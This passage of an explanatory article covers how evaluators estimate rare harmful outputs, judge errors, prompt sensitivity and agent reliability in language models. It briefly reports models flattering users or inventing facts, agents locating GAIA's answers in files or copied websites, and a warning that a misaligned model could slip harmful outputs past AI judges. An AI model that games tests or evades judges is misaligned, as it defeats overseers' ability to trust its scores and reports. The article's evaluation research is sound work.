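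Rewording a question often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates would exaggerate the effect, so the researchers checked the effect with fresh runs. For each of 100 requests, they ran the original and the riskiest rewording 100 times each. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

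Chance cannot explain increases of that size, but changes in meaning may explain a few of them. In one original request, the user wanted to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the rewording made the request milder by leaving out the trick.

A company that wants to know how likely a model is to fail on a question therefore has to test many wordings of it. Testing each of the 7,725 rewordings 10,000 times would take about 77 million runs per model.

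### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events with fewer runs. The tester samples answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, then uses weights to correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. With k answers from the altered model,

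estimated risk = (1/k) × sum of [h(x) × p(x)/q(x)]

The weight p(x)/q(x) is small for answers that the altered model writes far more often than the original does. The estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

In the example below, a model can give only three answers to a query: a refusal and two harmful answers, X and Y.

| Answer | Original model, p(x) | Altered model, q(x) | Weight, p(x)/q(x) |
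|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 |
| X | 0.008% | 40% | 0.0002 |
| Y | 0.002% | 10% | 0.0002 |

The original model's true risk is 0.01%, or 0.0001. In 1,000 runs, the altered model gives about 500 harmful answers, each with a weight of 0.0002. Refusals add nothing because their h(x) is 0. The harmful answers' weights add up to about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.0001, the true risk.

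The standard error of this estimate is about 3% of the true risk. Plain sampling would need ten million runs to do as well.

Real savings are much smaller because an altered model makes some harmful answers far more likely and others only slightly more likely, so the weights vary. Angell and colleagues report matching the estimates from 10,000 plain runs with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. About 500 were enough for risks of around one in 10,000, which 500 plain runs would miss 95% of the time. At 500 runs each, the 7,725 rewordings take about 3.9 million runs instead of 77 million. Researchers can also use the estimates to forecast the risk of untested queries.

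The method also worked for harmless questions that can lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts. When asked about the Pacific tree octopus, a fictional animal, Llama-3.1-8B answered in one run that it had found no reliable information and in another described the octopus as a real species. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every number of runs, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer of the two behaviors.

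### How accurate the estimates are

Yang and colleagues explain that importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model seldom produces a type of harmful answer that accounts for much of the original model's risk. If the altered model in the example gave answer Y in 49.99% of runs and answer X in only 0.01%, X would have a weight of 0.8.

About 90% of tests with 1,000 runs would not include X and would give a risk estimate of one in 50,000, a fifth of the true value. Most of the others would include X once and give an estimate about eight times too high. The estimates would be correct on average, but a tester who ran one test would almost certainly get a wrong answer. The low estimate would even look reliable, because it would come from about 500 harmful answers with identical weights.

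Plain sampling can expose such errors only when harmful answers are common enough to appear in the sample. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain runs, which cannot measure risks much below one in 10,000. Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of five in a trillion for a request to Phi-4. At that rate, a harmful answer would occur about once in 200 billion plain runs, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and the check would not reveal it.

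For this reason, Yang and colleagues tested their own version of importance sampling on events whose probability they could calculate, such as the small model GPT-2 producing a particular token. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is accurate enough to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from a risk of one in ten million, but not to confirm that a model meets an exact target.

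Liu and colleagues retested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 runs per estimate, and got much worse results. For three categories of harmful request, the average estimates differed by 31%, 44% and 129% from the rates in 10,000 plain runs. Those rates were between 0.25% and 3.8%, high enough that 1,024 plain runs should have given more accurate estimates.

But the altered model in this trial was hardly more harmful than the original, and on disinformation it gave harmful answers slightly less often (2.3% of runs, compared with 2.6%). The poor results may therefore reflect a badly tuned altered model, in which case the 10- to 20-fold saving would depend on careful preparation.

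Liu and colleagues propose a method that works with the unaltered model. The model starts many answers at once, and at intervals the software groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to become harmful. It copies the riskier ones and drops some of the others, then adjusts the answers' weights so that the total probability of each group stays the same. If 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers seem risky, they represent 1% of the probability. The software might continue 500 copies of them, each with a weight of 0.002%.

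The errors for the same three categories were 14%, 16% and 26%. For a rarer event, with a probability of about one in 80,000, the best versions needed about half as many runs as plain sampling, a much smaller reduction than 10 to 20 times.

### False alarms from an AI judge

Nobody can read millions of answers, so these studies rely on AI judges. Let r be the true rate of harmful outputs, s the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

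flagged rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)

Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's outputs is harmful, and a judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million outputs, the judge flags 90 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones. The measured rate is about 11 times the true rate, even though the judge classifies 99.9% of harmless outputs correctly.

Importance sampling does not solve this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including those it flags by mistake. In the three-answer example, refusals have a weight of 2, so if the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 1,000 runs, the estimated risk would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0021.

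Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction, which comes from solving the formula for r:

r = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

The tester estimates s and f from human-labeled outputs. This is practical for ordinary accuracy scores but much harder for rare failures. With 1,000 labeled harmless outputs, an f of 0.1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times the true rate r in the example. Reducing that error to a tenth of r would take about ten million labels.

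*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to set a pass mark for the flagged rate. For a target of one in a million and the judge in the example, the pass mark would be 0.10009%. The judge would flag 0.1% of outputs even if none were harmful, so a tester could hardly tell the two rates apart. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of expert labels with a much larger set of judge labels, but if the outputs for experts to label were chosen at random, they would probably include no examples of a very rare failure.

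Having people check only the outputs that the judge flags is more practical. In three million runs, the judge in the example would raise about 3,000 false alarms, which a small team could read. With importance sampling, the team could start with the flagged answers that have the largest weights. The remaining error would come from harmful outputs that the judge missed. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model might produce such outputs.

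Some judges also raise far fewer false alarms than the one in the example. The graders that Williams and colleagues used flagged self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 responses. Those flags include any false alarms, so the graders' false-alarm rate for that category was at most about 3.7 per 100,000.

The same reasoning applies to the StrongREJECT results, where a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of requests after 10,000 runs. The judge flagged at least one answer on only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were equally common for every model, they could explain at most about 17.9% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, far fewer than the 74% flagged. The rates may differ, though, since models word their harmless answers differently.

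### Newer models and closed models

The five models were small and are now old, and they answered single questions without writing out their reasoning first, so their results are weak evidence about today's leading models. But the volume-of-use argument doesn't depend on them, and the rates for GPT-5.4 show that rare failures persisted in a much more capable model.

Angell and colleagues expect importance sampling to extend to reasoning models and to whole conversations, where the tester would multiply the weights from each turn. But small differences would compound. If an altered model made one conversation twice as likely at every turn and another half as likely, their weights after ten turns would be about 0.001 and 1,000, so a few conversations with large weights could dominate the estimate. This is a serious problem for agents, which may take hundreds of steps and can do harm at any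 of them.

Importance sampling requires the probability of each answer under both models, and the method of Angell and colleagues also requires access to the model's internal workings. Developers have both, but outside testers of a closed model such as Claude usually don't.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, offer a partial solution that needs only prompts and responses. They estimated how often models write extremely long answers. They began with 1,000 random prompts and selected the 10% with the longest answers. They then created variations of those prompts, keeping only those whose answers were at least as long as the shortest answer in the selected group. They repeated this process, raising the minimum length each time.

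For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the threshold rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. The first three thresholds each kept 10% of the answers, and 33.5% of the last group reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, in which plain sampling would have found only one such answer on average. For GPT-5.4 at its extra-high effort setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

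This approach works well for length because the tester can see which prompts are getting closer to the limit. Harm is harder to measure by degree, since a refusal gives little sign of how close the model came to a harmful answer. The prompts were random strings of tokens, not questions from users, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. Changing how the prompts were generated shifted the estimates for some open models by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore caution against treating the results as failure rates in real use. An outside tester who wants to know how often a closed model gives harmful answers still needs either a very large number of plain runs or the developer's help.

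## How much of the spread comes from the test

If a model scores 90% with one wording of a test and 80% with another, something other than inconsistency in the model could explain the whole ten-point spread. The second wording may pose a harder task, or it may lead the model to phrase correct answers in a way the scoring software doesn't recognize. The servers running the model may also have introduced small numerical differences.

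Testers can check these explanations separately by rescoring the saved answers with a better method, repeating an identical prompt many times, or giving both wordings to people to see whether one is harder. When several causes act at once, testers need a way to estimate how much of the spread comes from each.

### Generalizability theory

Cronbach and colleagues introduced generalizability theory in a 1972 book, and language testers have since used it to measure how much a student's grade depends on the examiner, the task and the day. Classical test theory combines all of these into a single error term, while generalizability theory gives each its own *variance component*, the part of the total variance that comes from that source.

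The tester first chooses the *object of measurement*, the thing the scores are supposed to tell apart. The objects are items if the tester wants to know which tasks one model can do, and models if the tester wants to know which model is best. The other things that vary, such as the wording, the run or the judge, are *facets*. The tester also has to decide which wordings or judges are acceptable substitutes for one another, because the results apply only to that set.

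In the example below, one model attempts four items in two wordings, and the table gives its success rate over many runs.

| Item | Wording A | Wording B | Item average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Wording average | 70% | 60% | 65% |

The item averages have a variance of 0.0825 around the overall average of 65%, and the wording averages have a variance of 0.0025. If these two effects simply added up, item 2 would have a success rate of 75% with wording A (its average of 70% plus wording A's advantage of 5 points). Its actual rate is 90%. The extra 15 points are an *interaction*, an effect specific to this combination of wording and item. The average squared interaction over all eight cells is 0.0125. The rest of the variance comes from differences between runs and equals the average of p(1 − p) over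 the cells, or 0.13.

| Source | Variance component | Share of variance in one answer | Share of variance in a test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.0825 | 36% | 37% |
| Wordings | 0.0025 | 1% | 57% |
| Items × wordings | 0.0125 | 5% | 3% |
| Runs | 0.13 | 57% | 3% |

The last column applies to the model's average score on a larger test with 100 items, two wordings and ten runs of each combination, assuming the variance components stay the same. Averaging divides the item component by 100, the wording component by 2, the interaction by 200 and the run component by 2,000. Wording goes from the smallest source to the largest because adding items or runs does not reduce its contribution. A statement that wording causes 1% or 57% of the variance therefore means little unless the tester also states which score the variance refers to.

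The theory also distinguishes two kinds of error. *Relative error* includes everything that could change the order of the objects. *Absolute error* also includes whatever raises or lowers all of them together. If the objects are items and the tester uses W wordings with R runs of each,

relative error = (items × wordings) / W + runs / (W × R)

absolute error = relative error + wordings / W

A researcher who wants to know which items are hardest for the model needs a small relative error. A company that will use the model only for tasks it gets right 90% of the time needs a small absolute error, because an unusually easy wording could raise its score on every item above that threshold.

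The *generalizability coefficient* is the variance of the objects divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error. For the four items, it is 0.37 with a single run. Ten runs of one wording raise it to 0.76, but ten wordings with one run each raise it to 0.85 with the same number of runs, because they average over both wordings and runs.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a larger example with simulated data, in which three AI models grade 120 requests that language learners wrote to a professor. When one model repeats its grading with the same prompt, the agreement between its grades is 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the generalizability coefficient for a single grading is only 0.74, because other models and prompts would have ranked the requests differently. Repeated runs can't reveal this, since a model with a fixed prompt has the same tendencies each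 time.

Component estimates based on only a few wordings or models are very imprecise. In the same example, the estimate for differences in how strictly the three models grade is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

### Rigid scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research came from the scoring. They tested seven models with greedy decoding on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in their instructions and in details such as whether letters or numbers labeled the options.

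The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without using its written answer. This can go wrong if a template leads the model to begin with a phrase such as "The correct answer is". In the second method, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each written answer matched the correct one.

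On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the spread depended heavily on the scoring method. With the traditional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points.

Rankings also became more stable. For the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings under any two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50, so the choice of template could still change the models' order considerably.

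On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues scored answers with software that recognizes different forms of the same expression. Rankings were as stable with this software as with the AI judge, so the problem was rigid scoring rather than rule-based scoring in general.

Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all correct or all incorrect for 73% of the questions, which they present as evidence that templates hardly matter. But on the other 27%, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA, that share was 48%.

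Changes like these can cancel out in an average, as they did for Terra on *CrossProjection*. Gemma-2's answers changed between correct and incorrect on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions that people checked. Suppose a model takes a test of 1,000 questions, gets 14% of them right half the time, independently of one another, and always gets the same result on the rest. Its total score would have a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, close to the 0.5 that Hua and colleagues found. Their study is good evidence that rigid scoring exaggerated the effect of templates on average scores, but it does not show that a user who rewords a question will get the same answer.

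Rigid matching also can't explain the gaps Cao and colleagues found between the best and worst wordings, because an AI judge scored those answers.

### Disagreement between AI judges

Replacing a rigid scoring rule with an AI judge can add a new source of spread. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2 points across templates when it judged its own answers, and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

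Judges matter more when there is no answer key. Messing (2026) applied generalizability theory to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three AI judges decided whether 141 responses from four models were safe. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions accounted for less than 0.5% by itself, but another 12.4% came from the wording affecting some judges more than others.

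Adding more questions does not cure this problem. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, treats the tested system as the object of measurement and considers a test with a single judge. As the number of questions grows, the highest possible generalizability coefficient is

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of systems × judges)

If a judge favors one model's style, adding questions won't remove that bias, which limits how high the coefficient can go. Anand collected 350,000 judgments to measure this limit. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, a single judge scoring answers from 0 to 5 could reach a coefficient of at most 0.80 when the tester chose from six current judges, and 0.60 when the choice also included three weaker or less typical ones. The limit rose to 0.99 when judges compared two answers instead of scoring each alone. But an answer then won 8.6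 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so testers have to use both orders.

A test can also hide spread. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed requests to the judges saved earlier responses and returned identical copies in 99.8% of repeated runs. The judges would have appeared perfectly consistent if Anand had not checked the response IDs.

### Sensitivity that better scoring does not remove

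In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues collected more than 250 million model predictions to study how changes to a prompt combine. They took 7,800 multiple-choice questions and varied the instruction, the symbols that label the options, the punctuation between options, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. This gave more than 6,500 versions of each question. Their software found the option closest in meaning to the model's answer and checked whether that option was correct, so the answer did not have to match an option exactly.

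Large differences remained. Mistral 7B's accuracy, averaged over all the other changes, varied by 8 points with the phrasing of the instruction. OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, ranged from 1% to 99%.

The extreme range in the OLMo result exists only because the test keeps the correct option in the same position throughout a version. Random guessing among HellaSwag's four options would score about 25%, so a score of 1% suggests a systematic preference for certain positions. Some versions put the correct option first in every question. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% on those, and zero if the correct option were always last. Such a preference is a real fault in the model, but on an ordinary benchmark, where the correct option's position varies, the same model would score about 25% every time.

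Habba and colleagues also found some questions that a model answered correctly in every version and others that it always got wrong. Adding worked examples to the prompt made accuracy less variable, though accuracy often still varied by more than 20 points. All the models were small and open, with at most 8 billion parameters.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models by altering the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the type of change. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points. Among changes to individual words, such as adding typos or extra spaces, the most harmful lowered it by 6.5 points. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 and 9.3 points.

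The default settings gave every word a 50% chance of containing a typo, so the losses are more relevant to badly garbled text than to an ordinary message with one or two mistakes.

Romanou and colleagues estimate that these changes account for about half of the variance in most open models' answers and more than a quarter in the commercial models'. They ran each version only once, so these shares also include any differences between runs, and they describe the shares as upper limits.

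Messing's results for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, look very different. Items accounted for 72.2% of the variance and wording for only 2.7%, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings of the instruction. The two studies are compatible because Messing changed only the instruction and divided up the variance of an average score, while Romanou and colleagues damaged the text of the questions and divided up the variance of individual answers.

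Messing had also tried a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses ran too long, and the software cut them off. If Messing had kept this wording and marked the unfinished responses wrong, the share due to wording would have been 70% instead of 2.7%.

Sensitivity can be worse when questions have no correct answer. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models and had each model answer as five different people, based on written descriptions. They also wrote each description, question and instruction in five equivalent ways and used five sets of symbols for the answer scale, such as 1 to 5 or A to E.

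Switching between two equivalent prompts typically moved a model's answers by half a step to a full step on the five-step scale. Changing the instruction or the symbols usually had a larger effect than paraphrasing the question or the description. For many questions, these four changes together explained more of the variation than the choice of person did, even though only the person should have affected the answers.

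Schwager and colleagues read the answers from token probabilities, so Hua and colleagues' objection applies to part of this result. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written answers may differ from its most probable first token, and that someone would have to repeat the experiment with written answers to settle the matter. The largest models they tested had only 14 billion parameters and did no reasoning before answering.

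### Identical prompts and the serving system

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, sent identical prompts to five models through commercial services, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. They ran each of eight tasks ten times. A model's accuracy differed by as much as 15 points between its best and worst runs.

They also calculated a best and a worst possible score, which are the ceiling and floor for ten runs (pass@10 and pass^10).

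| Model and task | Best possible | Median run | Worst possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, following directions | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 88% | 69% | 44% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, college mathematics | 75% | 31.5% | 3% |

Mixtral had the largest gap, at 72 points. Its median accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that guessed afresh each time would have an even larger gap, with a best possible score of about 94% and a worst near zero. But GPT-4o did much better than guessing on the same questions and still had a gap of 44 points.

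The serving system seems to have caused these differences. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the usual speed optimizations, its output was the same every time. The model also matters, because numerical differences change an answer only when the model gives its top tokens nearly equal probabilities. Longer answers were less stable, probably because they contain more of these near-ties.

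In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released batch-independent versions of the main calculations. With these, Qwen3-8B produced identical output in 1,000 runs, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

SGLang and another widely used serving program, vLLM, have adopted this approach although it is slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output could reduce the speed of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why companies use repeatable serving mostly for debugging and verification. Its method generates text at full speed, checks it with a repeatable calculation, and goes back to correct any tokens that differ. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape, so that most of the faster standard calculations also give repeatable results. By November 2026, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) listed six such approaches for language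 models.

Even a repeatable system guarantees the same output only on the same hardware and software. *DiFR* (2025) points out that real services often use several types of processor and different software, so two companies offering the same model may return different answers.

Whether variation from the serving system counts as the model's own depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher comparing two sets of weights should remove it if possible. A customer who buys access to a model also gets the serving system, so they should measure the two together.

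### What makes two items equivalent

All of these studies assume that the altered prompts were equivalent to the originals. Researchers use several criteria for equivalence, and a pair of items can meet one and fail another.

The easiest criterion to check is whether both items have the same correct answer. Romanou and colleagues use it and also require that the change not remove information needed to answer. An AI judge examined 2,400 altered questions and found five that failed, for example because a change had broken up the phrase "greater than". On a smaller sample, the judge agreed with human experts 94% of the time. Having the same answer is a weak criterion on its own, though, because "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is the square root of 16?" also meet it.

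A stricter criterion is that both items mean the same thing to the person asking. Habba and colleagues count two prompts as equivalent if their writer designed them to convey the same meaning, but the writer may not have succeeded. A better check is to ask readers who didn't write the prompts. Romanou and colleagues had three experts rate paraphrases from 1 to 5, and mixed in some deliberately poor ones to make sure the experts would notice them. About 98% of the real paraphrases received a 4 or a 5.

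Automatic rewriting can introduce errors that readers would catch. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model replace words in benchmark questions with synonyms. Accuracy on MMLU fell by an average of 7.7 points across 23 models, compared with 1.6 points when only the sentence structure changed. In one of their examples, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Only the first is the name of Maslow's theory, so a student who had learned the theory might also hesitate. Part of the 7.7-point drop may therefore come from questions that became harder for anyone.

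Two items can have the same meaning and still test different skills. Telling a model to reply with only a letter tests whether it can answer without writing out its reasoning, which telling it to explain each step does not. Messing therefore requires equivalent prompts to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) are stricter in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, where they test AI judges with small changes such as typos, line breaks and synonyms, and treat a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. Testers can check whether two items test the same skill by listing the steps needed to solve each one, or by seeing whether models that solve one also tend to solve the other.

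Equal difficulty is the hardest criterion to establish. The tester can't judge it from the results of the model under test, because any two items on which the model performed differently would then count as unequal, and no model could ever be found inconsistent. Schwager and colleagues similarly note that prompts a model could not tell apart would produce no measurable differences.

Testing other models can partly show whether a new wording makes questions harder. If it lowers every model's score by about the same amount, it is probably harder in general. If it lowers only one model's score, the problem more likely lies with that model. In the synonym experiment, the 23 models kept almost the same ranking on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new orders, which is consistent with the questions having become harder overall. But models may also share a weakness that people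 don't have, so a variant that most models fail, like the one in Humanity's First Exam, is not necessarily harder for people.

The best way to check whether versions are equally hard is to give each one to a different group of people, as test publishers do with parallel forms. For a single pair of items, a tester would need about 680 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 85% in correct answers. It is more practical to pool many pairs and check whether one type of change, such as replacing words with synonyms, makes questions harder on average, although this could miss an individual item that became much harder.

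The right criterion for equivalence depends on what the tester wants to know. A question full of typos has the same meaning and answer as the original but is harder to read. A company whose customers make typos should treat the two versions as equivalent, because those customers expect the same answer either way. A researcher studying whether a model uses a skill consistently should not, because the typos also test how well the model reads damaged text.

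## Whether more capable models are more consistent

A model that gets every item right on every run cannot be inconsistent, so inconsistency has to disappear as accuracy approaches 100%. Researchers disagree about what happens in models well short of 100%. Some expect consistency to improve along with accuracy, which would leave little reason to measure it separately. Others find that accuracy can rise a lot while consistency hardly improves, and want developers to measure consistency and work on it directly.

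### Scoring the consistency of agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the fullest case for measuring consistency separately. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and *τ-bench*. GAIA has 165 questions that require steps such as browsing the web, reading files and running code. They used only the airline tasks from *τ-bench*, and kept 26 of the 50 because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

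Every agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In further tests they made tools fail at random and changed the format of dates and field names.

Their main measure of consistency uses p, the share of a task's five runs that succeed:

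outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

The formula compares the variance of the results, p(1 − p), with the largest value it can have, which is 0.25:

1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) scores 0. At p = 0.9, the score is 0.8², or 0.64. An agent that always fails (p = 0) scores (−1)², or 1, so it counts as perfectly consistent. With five runs, a task can score only 1 (five successes or none), 0.36 (four or one) or 0.04 (three or two).

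Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are, because a few runs often agree by chance. An agent that succeeded or failed at random on every task would score 0.2 on average, not 0. This bias raises every score by a fifth of its distance from 1, so it doesn't change the expected order of the agents.

Outcome consistency depends only on whether each run succeeds or fails. An agent that gives five different wrong answers to a question scores 1, the same as an agent that repeats one wrong answer five times. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure how much an agent's actions and costs vary between runs, and average the three results into one consistency score.

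Prompt robustness is the agent's accuracy on the paraphrases divided by its accuracy on the original tasks, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, prompt robustness is 0.90. Gains and losses that cancel out, like Terra's on *CrossProjection*, do not affect it.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability depends on how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because a rare catastrophic action could go unnoticed in a good average.

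### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, although accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. They suggest that the airline tasks are more structured, which makes consistent behavior easier.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs vary more. Agents generally took similar types of action in each run, but in a different order. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy much more for some models than for others. It had a larger effect on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

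Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, reports that four models released in 2026 (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) were noticeably more accurate than earlier models. Their reliability did not improve at nearly the same rate, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The team also corrected two problems. Its original formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as three. Some agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers, in a file they could access or on websites that host copies of the test. For the current results, the team used the new formula and blocked the leaks it had found.

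The dashboard's scores support the claim that consistency has lagged. Across the 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of 0.91 with calibration (how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate), but only 0.43 with outcome consistency and 0.12 with prompt robustness.

Accuracy correlates only weakly with outcome consistency, partly because an agent that fails every time is also consistent. The least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, close to the 0.81 to 0.87 of the four most accurate agents. The least consistent agent, at 0.55, has an accuracy of 50.3%. Leaving out the least accurate agent raises the correlation from 0.43 to 0.66. Consistent failure could also explain some of the cases in which a smaller model matched a larger one. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on the hardest questions than on the easy ones,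 probably because they failed the hardest ones consistently.

Calibration improved faster partly because accuracy rose. Suppose an agent says it is 95% confident about every task. Its calibration score is 1 minus the difference between its confidence and its accuracy, so the score is 0.55 if it succeeds half the time and 0.85 if it succeeds 80% of the time, even though the agent is no better at judging its own work. This matters for the airline tasks because every agent was overconfident on them. Agents made less progress at telling their successes from their failures, and on GAIA some recent models got worse at it.

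The small gain in overall reliability is also hard to compare with the gain in accuracy. Most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed formats, which left much of the robustness score little room to rise. The dashboard's overall reliability scores range from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The best reliability score closes 58% of the gap between the worst score and a perfect one, and the best accuracy closes 76%, so the two gains differ less than the raw figures suggest. The lack of improvement on GAIA among newer models is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion.

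Both benchmarks are narrow, and 26 airline tasks is a small sample. The researchers also used only one software setup for each benchmark, and a different setup could change how consistent an agent is.

### Whether accuracy makes consistency redundant

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, so reliability doesn't need to be evaluated separately. A model with 100% accuracy always succeeds, and full confidence in its answers is always justified. They compare this to fairness, where a classifier that makes no errors cannot make more errors about one group of people than about another.

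They accept that the argument holds for perfect models but call it "practically vacuous" for current ones, because agents score far below 100% on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two models with the same accuracy below 100% can differ as Models A and B do, and a developer can fix Model A's failures more easily because it keeps failing the same tasks.

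How much two such models can differ in consistency depends on their accuracy. If a model's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency over many runs must be between (2a − 1)² and 1.

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

An agent with 80% accuracy, like the best on the dashboard, can have almost any level of outcome consistency, but at 99% the possible range is very small. The objection is therefore reasonable for tasks that a model has nearly mastered, but not for the tasks on which people currently test agents. Even at 99%, a small amount of inconsistency matters to a user who needs a hundred successes in a row.

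### Agreement across 24 versions of a question

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that consistency follows from accuracy, and that researchers could put less effort into measuring consistency. They tested nine open models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where models judge whether a film review is positive or negative, and the hardest was GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions.

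Every question came in 24 versions, which combined two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random noise (such as tabs in place of spaces) and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24, whether or not the answer was right.

Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness across all combinations of model and dataset. On IMDB, the models were 95% to 97% accurate, and for 81% to 94% of the questions they gave the same answer to all 24 versions. If a model had an independent 97% chance of answering each version correctly, it would get all 24 right for only 48% of the questions (0.97²⁴).

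The 48% figure is for a model like Model B. Real models' errors are concentrated on fewer questions than Model B's, so beating 48% is less impressive than it sounds.

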